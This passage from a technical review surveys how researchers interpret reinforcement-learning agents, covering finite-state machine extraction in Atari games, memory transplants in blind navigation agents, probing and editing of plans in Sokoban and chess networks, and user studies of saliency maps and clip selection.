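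The Pong agent used fewer than 400 of the roughly 3 × 10³⁰ codes possible with 64 units. After merging, 3 states and 10 kinds of observation were enough for a perfect score of 21.

Unlike most of the saliency methods, this one has passed a test with known answers. Koul and colleagues built three artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. One task needed no memory, one needed only a counter, and one needed both memory and observations. Their method recovered the correct machine in 11 of 12 runs.

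The Atari machines showed how little memory some agents need. In Pong, the next state depended only on the observation, so the machine needed no memory. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the machine had a single state and always moved up. The Bowling machine ignored the screen and played an opening sequence of actions followed by a repeating loop, behaviour that is hard to notice in a replay.

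Other games were less suitable. The Breakout agent scored 773 points, but its best machine scored 423, partly because it failed to press the fire button after clearing the first wall, a rare moment that the autoencoders had reconstructed badly. Someone studying such a machine element by element could miss the unusual situations that matter most.

Small machines are not necessarily easy to interpret either. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that merging states grouped very different situations together. In Ms. Pac-Man, a single state received frames from the start of the game, its end and a moment when a ghost was very close. They therefore kept the larger machines and simplified only the drawing, for example by replacing a long unbranched sequence with one arrow. This left the decision points, the states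 where the next step depends on the observation.

The Pong drawing had one decision point, which the agent reached once per round, with three possible loops leading from it. Danesh and colleagues compared the screens that led to different loops and found that they differed around the ball and the tips of the paddles. The agent's choice of loop followed a very slight difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, though an analyst could easily conclude from the screens that the agent was aiming. When the researchers removed all the loops but one, the machine still scored 21.

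They applied this pruning to every game, removing branches one at a time as long as the score held up:

| Game | States | Decision points | After pruning | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
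| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |

All seven Atari machines in the study could play equally well without input from the screen. The same was true of much stronger agents trained with another method, R2D2. The machines for CartPole and Lunar Lander, where chance plays a part, still needed observations. In CartPole, the remaining decision points made sense, since the machine switched from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's speed crossed a threshold.

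Koul and colleagues found a machine that plays Pong using only the screen, while Danesh and colleagues found one that uses only memory. Both results can be right because this version of the game runs the same way every time. If the screen always looks the same at a given moment, a table that matches each screen to an action and a fixed list of actions can produce identical play. Neither machine shows which of these the original network relied on.

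This also limits what we can conclude from the pruned machines about the earlier interpretations of saliency maps. They make it more plausible that the Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues was playing a fixed series of moves, because that is enough to win. But a machine built from recorded play has no entry for a ball in an unexpected place, whereas the network may react to it sensibly. Inserting one random action early in the game would help test this. If the network recovers and the pruned machine doesn't, the network is using the screen.

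When Danesh and colleagues added chance to the Atari games, different episodes passed through mostly different states, so the machine became too large to interpret. The four-item Doom task might cause the same difficulty because every episode has a new maze. But if the agent stores only its progress, we can hope to find four groups of states, with each pick-up leading from one group to the next.

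### Moving a memory into another agent

Researchers can also test an agent's memory by giving it to another agent. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans and colleagues trained agents to walk to a given point in virtual copies of real houses. The agents could sense only their own position and heading. They reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes in new houses, often by following walls. Their path efficiency averaged 62.9 per cent, measured as the shortest possible distance divided by the distance walked, with failures counted as zero.

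To find out how far back the agents' memory mattered, the researchers rebuilt it at every step from only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agents almost never reached the goal. Their results improved until k reached about 1,000, which corresponds to 89 metres of movement. The older information does seem to help, because agents trained from the start with a limit of 256 steps also fell short. Unfamiliarity with a shortened memory might explain poor results in agents trained with a full one, but not in these.

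For the transplant, an agent first walked from a start S to a target T. The researchers then copied its final memory into a second agent at S and trained that agent to reach T. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0 per cent, 22 points better than the first agent's, but this overstates the memory's benefit, partly because the test left out episodes where the first agent failed. Two control groups give a fairer estimate. One group of second agents started with an empty memory, and the other received the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the same path. Agents given the trained memory did 13 points better than either group.

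The memory was equally useful for walking back from T to S, and the second agent sometimes took shortcuts through places the first had never visited. A stored list of turns would not easily explain either result. The researchers also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the memory, limited to the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The overlap between the predicted and actual floor plans averaged 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for untrained ones, where 100 per cent is a perfect match. Some of the detail in the predicted plans must come from general patterns the decoder learned about houses, such as that one corridor wall usually has another opposite it.

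Detours in which the agent walked in a rough loop were harder to decode from the memory than the rest of the path. This may be why the second agent could leave them out.

The experiment with shortened memories shows that the first agent needed its older observations, but not that it relied on a map. Overwriting part of the map during the first agent's walk would test more directly whether it did.

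The result may not apply to agents that can see. The researchers found no convincing evidence of a floor plan in the memories of agents that had a depth camera as well as all the blind agents' information. They suspect that sighted agents can succeed with simpler strategies. That fits the Doom experts' impression that their agent did not store the positions of all the items it saw.

### Memories that training never changed

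The blind agents' memories were useful only after training, but other agents do well with recurrent units that training never changes. Wang and colleagues published a broad test of this in October 2026. Besides the task with a one-bit cue, they compared frozen and trained units in three sets of partially observable tasks:

| Tasks | Trained LRU | Frozen LRU | Frozen GRU relative to trained |
|---|---|---|---|
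| 18 settings of simple games and puzzles | 0.458 | 0.464 | 89% |
| Seven settings of simulated robot control | 831.9 | 791.8 | 92% |
| Four games played from pixels | 0.624 | 0.694 | 95% |

In three of the 18 puzzle settings, agents with no memory scored as well as all the others, so those settings can't show the effect of freezing. The frozen and trained agents in the puzzles also used different learning rates, which may have affected the comparison. On the hardest level of a pole-balancing task, an agent without memory scored 0.17, one with a frozen GRU 0.70 and one with a trained GRU 1.00. Random recurrent weights therefore provided much of the benefit of memory there, but not all of it.

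The trained layers around the recurrent units also affect performance. When Wang and colleagues also froze the small "mixer" layers that follow each unit, the frozen LRU's average in the puzzles fell from 0.464 to 0.392. The trained layers apparently learn what to feed into a random memory and how to read its output.

Results from timing tasks are mixed. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, found that an agent with a frozen, random LSTM learned to judge time intervals as well as one with a trained LSTM. But *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (2024) reports that agents with frozen LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks could not learn an interval-timing task in a 3D environment. The researchers' own memory design succeeded with fixed weights that they had calculated for the purpose, so the other agents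 failed because their weights were random, not simply because they were untrained.

Even patterns that look meaningful can come from the starting weights. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) examines an agent that had to compare two time intervals. About 21 per cent of its units were "time cells", which are active at a particular moment in a delay, and 62 per cent rose or fell steadily. The part of the network that governs how its internal state changes over time stayed almost the same throughout training, although neuroscientists might well see these activity patterns as signs of a learned clock.

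A hidden state can therefore keep information, and even show readable patterns, when the recurrent weights are untrained. Organising that information for a task may still require training, as it did for the blind agents' spatial memory and apparently for the teammate neuron in the Capture the Flag agents.

Training a second Doom agent on the same four-item task, with its GRU frozen at random weights, could settle whether the original agent's GRU learned to keep a record of collected items. An element in the second agent might still turn blue at the health pack, because the trained image layers could send a strong signal at that moment and the random GRU could retain it. If such elements were as common as in the original agent, they would not be evidence that the original GRU had learned to keep this record.

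## Drawing a Sokoban agent's plan and altering it

The edit suggested for the Doom agent's flags is a thought experiment, but Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind on an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they decoded the agent's future moves from its hidden state and drew them as arrows on the board. They then edited the hidden state to see whether the agent would follow different arrows.

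### The game and the agent

A Sokoban level is an 8 by 8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right, pushes a box by walking into it, and has to get every box onto a target. It can't pull a box or push two at once, so a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The whole board is always in view, so the agent uses memory mainly to continue a calculation from one move to the next.

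The agent uses the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) design, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent layers, each with a memory laid out like the board and 32 numbers for every square. At each update, a square's numbers depend mainly on those of the squares around it. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and Bush and colleagues call each run a tick. This gives nine successive updates, so information about a distant wall or target can travel several squares before the agent acts.

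Bush and colleagues trained the agent through rewards for 250 million steps, without giving it a simulator of the game or a search procedure. It solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had never seen. Agents of this type solve more levels if researchers make them stand still for a few steps first, as if they were using the time to plan.

None of this proves that the agent plans. A large collection of rules of thumb might solve many levels, and might also work better with more time to combine information from across the board. Bush and colleagues therefore set three conditions for planning. The agent must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does.

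### Two labels for every square

The researchers guessed that the agent might store its plan square by square. They defined two labels for each square:

- The agent label gives the side from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- The box label gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Either label is "never" if the event won't happen again in the episode.

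Suppose that four squares in a row are numbered 1 to 4. The agent stands on square 1, a box is on square 2, and square 4 is a target. A second box is directly above square 3, and its target is directly above that. The agent moves right twice, which puts the first box on its target, then up once, which does the same for the second. It steps back down onto square 3, leaves to the left and doesn't return. The labels for square 3 change as follows:

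| Moment | Agent label | Box label |
|---|---|---|
| Start | from the left | right |
| After move 1, with the first box on square 3 | from the left | right |
| After move 2, with the agent on square 3 | from above | never |
| After move 3, with the agent above square 3 | from above | never |
| After move 4, with the agent back on square 3 | never | never |

At the start, square 3 is an ordinary empty square, and its labels depend entirely on moves the agent has not yet made, so researchers can fill them in only once the episode is over. The labels record what this agent does, including its mistakes, rather than what a perfect player would do.

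### Probes with 160 parameters

To predict a square's label, a probe takes the 32 numbers g that one layer stores for that square and computes a score for each of the five possible labels:

score of label k = wₖ · g.

The probe predicts the label with the highest score. It has 160 parameters, 32 weights for each of five labels, and uses the same weights for every square. A probe this small can do little to work out a route by itself. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels.

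Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore calculated an F1 score for each label, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and averaged the five. A probe that always answered "never" would score below 0.2. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board instead of the agent's memory. They also tried probes that received a block of 3 by 3 squares. The averages of their published scores are:

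| Probe input | Agent label, 1 square | Agent label, 3 × 3 | Box label, 1 square | Box label, 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The larger block improves results a lot for the baseline but only a little for the agent's memory. This suggests that the agent stores each square's label mostly at that square.

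The one-square baseline is easy to beat. A square of the board can be in only seven states, such as "wall" or "box on a target", so its probe has at most seven different inputs. The agent's numbers for the same square also include information from the surrounding squares, so an untrained copy of the network would be a stronger control. Bush and colleagues did something close to this by training new probes for every million steps of the agent's early training. The scores rose mostly then, so the architecture alone does not account for them.

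The method also gave evidence against an alternative guess, that the agent stores a list of moves such as "left, left, up, right", with one entry per future step. The researchers trained probes with 10,240 parameters on an entire layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than the baseline, so the agent does not appear to store such a list, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

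### Arrows on the board

The researchers draw the plan by putting an arrow on each square whose predicted label is a direction and leaving the others empty. The arrows tend to form paths from boxes to targets, although some plans have gaps or wrong arrows, especially for the agent's own movement.

Drawing the arrows after every tick shows how a plan develops. In some levels, a path grew forwards from a box, and in others it grew backwards from a target until it reached a box. Several paths could grow in the same tick. The plans also changed. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from part of the board, but a few ticks later they showed a longer route. In another, two boxes had paths to the same target until one path switched to a different target.

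Bush and colleagues describe such changes as the agent evaluating its plan and realising it won't work. The pictures show arrows disappearing from one route and appearing on another. This could also happen if information about an obstacle took a few ticks to arrive. The researchers built these levels by hand to make the patterns easy to see, so the examples don't show how common the patterns are in ordinary play.

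They also drew the arrows in levels unlike those in training. The agent still produced routes from boxes to targets when there were six boxes or when the agent itself was missing from the board. The arrows moved to another route when a wall appeared across the first one, but when a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, the arrows changed in only some levels.

To measure the effect of extra time, the researchers built levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter later. If the warning against that push has to spread backwards from the far end of the corridor, the agent should need more time when the corridor is longer. The agent solved at least half the levels immediately when corridors were 2 squares long, but had to stand still for three steps to do so when they were 14 squares long. This fits the backward-growing arrows well, because the time needed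 would not depend on corridor length if the agent checked only the entrance.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent uses the labels, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights to the agent's memory at a chosen square:

new g = g + wₖ.

This edit raises the score for label k, so an analyst would see the arrow for k on the square. The researchers built 25 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. They rotated and mirrored these levels to get 200 of each kind. Without any edit, the agent takes the short option.

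The researchers added "never" to squares on the short route at every step. They also added an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size:

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
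|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits, used as a control, sent the agent the long way in up to a third of cases. Disturbing the memory near the short route is apparently sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. Edits using the probe weights did so much more often, and afterwards the arrows on squares that the researchers had not edited also followed the long route.

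Marking the short route "never" could work like a temporary wall without involving a plan. When the researchers left out this marking and only added arrows on the long route, the success rate fell sharply for the agent's path but much less for the box's route. The evidence that the agent uses the labels to lay out a route is therefore stronger for the box labels than for the labels on its own path.

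The results of a further experiment are harder to explain by damage to the network. The researchers took 200 levels in which the agent always blocked a corridor with its first push. Adding an arrow that pointed the box out of the way, or the agent into the corridor, let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed. In layer 2, however, the arrow for the box did no better than a random edit, though the arrow for the agent was very effective.

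### Good predictions, weak effects

Bush and colleagues ran their route edits on levels they had designed. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another DRC agent and tested it on the hardest set of standard levels. They used the same two kinds of label and added probes for which box the agent would push next and which target it would fill next.

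They also made a more precise edit. If h is the agent's memory and p the probe's weights for the desired label, the new memory is

h′ = h + max(0, α − p · h) × p ÷ ‖p‖².

This is the smallest change that raises the label's score to α. Suppose that the score p · h is 4, α is 30 and ‖p‖² is 2. The edit adds 13p, which raises the score by 26 to exactly 30. If the score is already above α, nothing changes. For the direction labels, the researchers also set the scores of the competing labels to zero. They then counted how often the agent acted as the new label said:

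| Probe | F1 score | Edits that worked | At least one of the alternatives worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next-box probe reads information that the agent encodes but has not been shown to use. It predicted slightly better than the agent-direction probe, yet editing the memory along its weights changed the agent's choice of box in only about one case in eighteen. The information may be a by-product of the routes, which already imply which box comes next. An analyst who displayed the probe's output beside a replay would see it repeatedly predict the right box, and could easily conclude that this information decides the agent's next move.

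The last column counts a success if any of three alternative directions worked. Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three because they noticed that the agent often ignored an edit that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. But three attempts would succeed more often than one anyway. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 49.3 per cent per attempt would produce at least one success 87 per cent of the time, and a rate of 7.1 per cent would do so 20 per cent of the time. Both results are close to those in the table, so the higher rates do not by themselves confirm that dead ends explain the failures.

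The agent-direction result looks very different from that of Bush and colleagues, whose edits to the agent's path worked in over 90 per cent of cases. But Bush and colleagues edited many squares over many steps, on levels where the agent could walk freely along either path. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the agent stood, so the rest of its memory still pointed the old way. They suggest this contradiction could explain some of the failures.

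### An agent that walks in circles

The box arrows also helped to explain why the agent in the replays sometimes walked in a small circle without touching any box, even though each step incurs a penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues proposed that it was gaining time to complete its plan.

Most of the circles began in the first five steps of a level. The probes' F1 score averaged 51 per cent when a circle began, compared with 68 per cent at matching steps elsewhere. It then rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. The faster rise is weak evidence, because a worse plan has more room to improve. In a better test, the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start of each level, which removed about three quarters of the early circles. They also replaced individual circles with waiting. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before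 for 30 steps or more. If confusion about where to go had caused the circles, waiting probably would not have replaced them so well.

### How the arrows spread

A probe can show that a plan is present without explaining how the network produces it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in the weights of the 2024 agent. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, each a grid with one number per board square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by eye and found that they could read many of them without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. They named these path channels and counted 59, including some that combine several directions. The pattern in a channel is often shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so they had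 to correct for this to match it to the level.

They propose that a plan develops as follows. Small filters, or kernels, first activate path channels beside boxes, targets and the agent. Other kernels then copy the activity to the next square in the same direction, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker kernels pass it to a channel for a different direction, so a path usually turns only when it can't go straight. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along the path and erase it, leaving room for another route. If two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains. Separate long-term channels store later moves, so the plan for one box can cross a square that another box has to pass first.

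The researchers tested several parts of this account by changing the network:

| Claim | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels hold the long-term plan | Stop them from carrying values over between steps | Solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent |
| Other channels matter less | Do the same to the other 37 channels | Solve rate fell by 10.5 per cent |
| Negative values erase failed routes | Make the negative values positive | Long-term path survived in 85.1 per cent of cases, short-term path in 48.9 per cent |
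| Competing directions suppress each other | Cut the connections between "down" and "right" | Both routes stayed active in the level they tested |

The first two results are hard to compare on their own because one came from stopping 59 channels and the other from stopping 37. But stopping a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

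Editing the channels directly also clarified the earlier probe results. Edits to box channels worked in 86.3 per cent of cases, against 82.5 per cent for edits using the box probe. For the agent's own movement, the rates were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. The researchers explain that the probes gave weight to channels that vary along with the plan, so part of each edit changed numbers that didn't affect the action. They add that the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. This would help explain why edits to the agent's path had worked so well in the levels of Bush and colleagues, where the agent had to walk some distance first. The weak result from 2024 was therefore partly due to the probe and did not mean that the agent ignored the information.

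The mechanism also explains why the agent, which trained on small boards, failed on much larger ones, where its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. Suppose, as a simplification, that each copy keeps 90 per cent of the activity. After 20 squares, only 12 per cent is left. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 raises 0.9 to 1.08, so the signal no longer fades. When the researchers multiplied the relevant weights in the real network by 1.2, it solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, where the limit had been 15 by 15. A larger factor could make the activity chaotic, as the simplified example would also suggest.

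Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, similar extension kernels and signs of the competition between directions in four other networks they had trained separately. Their account does not explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan for no apparent reason.

### Does this count as planning?

Whether the agent plans depends mostly on what "evaluate" means. The box arrows clearly represent future moves, and editing them changes what the agent does, so the agent meets two of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning. For the third, that the agent evaluates its plans, they rely on examples in which it replaces an unworkable route with a better one.

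The 2024 study uses stricter terms. It calls a sequence of future actions a plan, and reserves "search" for a process that generates several plans, predicts their outcomes and picks the one with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent stored a value for each plan. The agent's benefit from extra time also didn't match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The researchers concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search in this sense.

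The 2025 study compares the strength of a path's activity to a value estimate and concludes that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. But one of its experiments shows how crude this "value" is. The researchers started the agent's memory with two partly drawn routes to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The agent chose the longer route because the signal along it was stronger when it arrived. When the researchers left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the agent chose the shorter.

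Although every extra step reduces its reward, the agent usually takes short routes because they connect sooner, not because it has compared their lengths. The network does check whether a route runs into a wall or another obstacle. "Planning" seems a fair word for building a route, dropping it when it is blocked and following what remains. There is much less evidence that the agent compares how good the alternatives are.

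### Other agents and other games

Sokoban and the DRC design suit this method unusually well because the effects of a move are local and the agent's memory has the same layout as the board. The researchers also guessed the right labels. The Doom agent's 128 hidden elements have no such layout, so an analyst would have to probe all of them together, as Jaderberg and colleagues did with their Capture the Flag agents. The analyst would also have to guess what a plan for collecting items consists of. Bush and colleagues suggest how the method might apply to Breakout. A probe could predict which bricks the agent will remove over the next ten hits, and a researcher could then edit the agent's internal representations to try to make it dig its tunnel somewhere else. That would test the old claims about tunnels much more directly than a saliency map.

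Bush and colleagues also obtained positive results from two other DRC designs and a network without recurrence, all playing Sokoban. In a design with nine layers and one tick per move, the layer where probes read the box routes most accurately was again not the best one to edit. Probes were somewhat more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but edits to the routes worked much better in layer 6. Their results for another game, a small version of Pac-Man, are preliminary, and that game is also played on a grid.

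Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a network very different from the Sokoban agent's: the one that suggests moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally searches through future positions, but they examined the network alone, with the search turned off. It is a transformer with 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

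The researchers used puzzles with one winning move and looked for signs of the move the player would make after the opponent's reply. They changed a detail of the position so that the winning move no longer worked, ran the network on the changed position, and copied the activations of a single square into a run on the original. In layer 10, copying the square where the later move would land lowered the log-odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Excluding the square that differed between the positions and the square where the first move lands, the largest effect among the other squares averaged 0.55. A probe also identified the later move with 92 per cent accuracy.

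This is good evidence that the network uses information about a future move, but it covers only selected positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In 83 per cent of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the player had sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the rest, and the researchers don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that how far the network looks ahead varies greatly with the position. He reports signs that it has information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and some evidence that it considers more than one line of play.

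A later result shows that a network can encode a plan internally without acting on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations from each of Leela's layers into its output stage to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 such positions and repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues. The later move in the winning line was still encoded, and interfering with it still lowered the probability of the winning move. Yet the network played a different move, which in 68.3 per cent of cases was a quiet move with no immediate threat. An analyst who had correctly decoded the winning line from the middle layers would have predicted the wrong move.

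Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play in the late layers. When they steered the network away from that preference, it found the winning move in 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. But about three quarters of the winning moves are checks, so a general push towards aggressive play would produce some of them anyway. The explanation would be more convincing if the same steering left the network's choices mostly unchanged in positions where a quiet move is best.

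## User studies of whether the pictures help people understand an agent

A picture of an agent can be accurate and still mislead the viewer, so some researchers have tested what people learn from these pictures. They show people replays, saliency maps or charts of a game agent, then score their answers to questions about it. Depending on the study, people predict the agent's next action, describe its strategy or say which of two agents is better. Some studies also collect ratings of trust or satisfaction, but these don't measure understanding, because a person can be pleased with an explanation and still draw the wrong conclusion. Correct predictions don't always show understanding either, since anyone who knows Pac-Man can often guess the next move without having learned anything about the agent.

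### Spotting a planted flaw

Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of two Breakout agents, one that relied on the hint pixels and one that had to use the rest of the screen. The two played almost identically. After answering multiple-choice questions, the students watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again:

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Plain video | With saliency map |
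|---|---|---|
| The agent that used the game screen | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that used the hint pixels | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who picked the sounder agent rose from 11 with the plain video to 18 with the map. After the plain video, 67.7 per cent thought the flawed agent mainly used the ball, but with the map, the same percentage correctly named the hint pixels.

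Everyone saw the plain video first, so the survey can't separate the effect of the map from that of a second viewing. Some students may also have guessed that the new display was supposed to change their minds. Still, a second viewing alone probably wouldn't have led students to favour the sounder agent, because the two agents played so similarly. Students who switched generally said they did so because the other agent attended to "the green dots".

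A more serious limitation is that the researchers planted the flaw in a few isolated pixels, where a saliency map would show it clearly. If an agent's flaw were that it forgets dead ends, there would be no such bright spot on the map. Even with the map, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the sounder agent.

### Predicting Pac-Man's next turn

Iyer and colleagues set a harder task, which was to predict an agent's next move in Ms. Pac-Man. Forty participants watched short clips of the agent playing, each ending just as it had to choose a direction. Half then saw three screenshots from the clip, and the other half saw object saliency maps of the same frames. The saliency group predicted the move correctly in 58.0 per cent of cases and the screenshot group in 56.5 per cent, which is not a significant difference.

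The maps showed objects as lighter or darker shapes, but left out the walls and didn't make clear what each object was. They may therefore have contained information that made up for the missing context. A group that saw both would have helped settle this, but the study didn't include one.

The results also differed widely between the ten scenarios, which the averages don't show. In one scenario, a cherry lay to the left of the agent and pellets below it. Three quarters of the screenshot group wrongly predicted that the agent would go for the cherry, while 60 per cent of the saliency group, whose map emphasised the pellets, correctly predicted that it would go down. The saliency group also did better in one other scenario, and the screenshot group did better in a third. None of these three differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for ten comparisons, but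 a test across all the scenarios did show that the effect of the maps varied.

People also needed practice to read the maps. In another task, participants watched a clip and judged whether three saliency frames came from it or from a different clip, in which Pac-Man was in the same area but moved differently. They were right 56.5 per cent of the time in the first ten trials and 65.5 per cent in the last ten. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

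### Reward bars and saliency maps

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with another kind of picture, reward bars. They wrote a simple strategy game in which the agent repeatedly had to attack one of four objects. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its allies suffered damage. The agent learned a separate value estimate for each of six kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly forts, and chose the action with the highest total:

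Q(s, a) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a).

The researchers drew each Qᵢ as a bar. Suppose the agent estimates +90 for damage to enemies and −30 for damage to allies if it attacks one fort, and +50 and −5 if it attacks another. The totals are 60 and 45, so the agent attacks the first fort even though it predicts that doing so will harm allies more. The bars add up to the total the agent uses to choose an action, whereas a saliency map also depends on how the researchers alter the input.

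The 124 participants had not majored in computer science or taken an AI course. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decision points, participants first predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

The group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The advantage for people who had seen saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

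Only eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent's estimates included large penalties for harming allies even when it attacked enemies. The estimates were pessimistic because the agent had sometimes attacked allies at random during training to explore.

Anderson and colleagues also credit the saliency maps with helping people notice that the agent changed its behaviour when it was close to death, because 10 of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen the maps. This is weak evidence, since about half of all participants saw maps. If the maps had no effect, at least 10 of the 15 would still have seen them about 15 per cent of the time.

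The extra information did not reliably improve predictions. At three decision points, the group with both pictures predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. In one of these cases, people without explanations could succeed by assuming the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both pictures tried to take everything they had seen into account. There may have been too much information. The researchers computed five kinds of saliency map for every bar, so four possible targets and six kinds of reward could produce up to 120 maps for a single decision. People with both pictures ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

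Scores on the description task may have been easier to improve because the bars gave away part of the answer. Participants received credit for saying that the agent tries to maximise its score, and 36 of the 46 who said this had seen bars showing expected points. Someone can repeat that principle without being able to work out what it implies in a particular position.

### Choosing which clips to show

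A long recording takes too much time to watch in full, so somebody has to choose which parts people see. Amir and Amir (2018) automated the choice with a program called HIGHLIGHTS, which Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) describe in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*. The program looks for states in which a wrong action would be costly. It defines the importance of a state s as

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

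At a junction with a ghost on the left, the value estimates might be 50 for going right and 5 for going left, so the importance is the difference, 45. In an empty corridor, they might be 30 and 29, so the importance is 1. In Amir and Amir's experiments, the program ran each agent through 50 simulations and kept the five most important moments, each as a clip of 40 steps.

The clips can look much alike if the most important moments are similar. A second version of the program therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important.

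Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time and asked 88 people, in two experiments, to pick the better agent in each pair. People chose correctly significantly more often when they watched HIGHLIGHTS clips than when they watched random ones.

Selected clips can still mislead viewers, because the program calculates a state's importance from the agent's own value estimates. If an agent has not learned that ghosts are dangerous, it may give almost equal values to running into a ghost and running away. The program would then treat the moment as unimportant and leave out the mistake that viewers most need to see. Dramatic moments are also unrepresentative, so an agent that escapes from ghosts skilfully but otherwise wanders about could look much better than its average score justifies.

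Huber and colleagues had to change the formula for a version of the game with nine actions. Their agents neglected some of these actions, so the lowest estimate could be arbitrary. They used the gap between the two highest estimates instead, but this can fail when actions overlap. Suppose "left" and "up-left" both lead to safety, with an estimate of 50 each, and every other action is fatal. The gap is zero, so the program would rate a life-or-death decision as unimportant.

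### Selected clips with and without saliency maps

Huber and colleagues then tested clip selection and saliency maps together on 133 people recruited online. Participants saw five clips of each agent, either selected or random, with or without a green saliency map. One agent had trained on the normal game score, one on rewards only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

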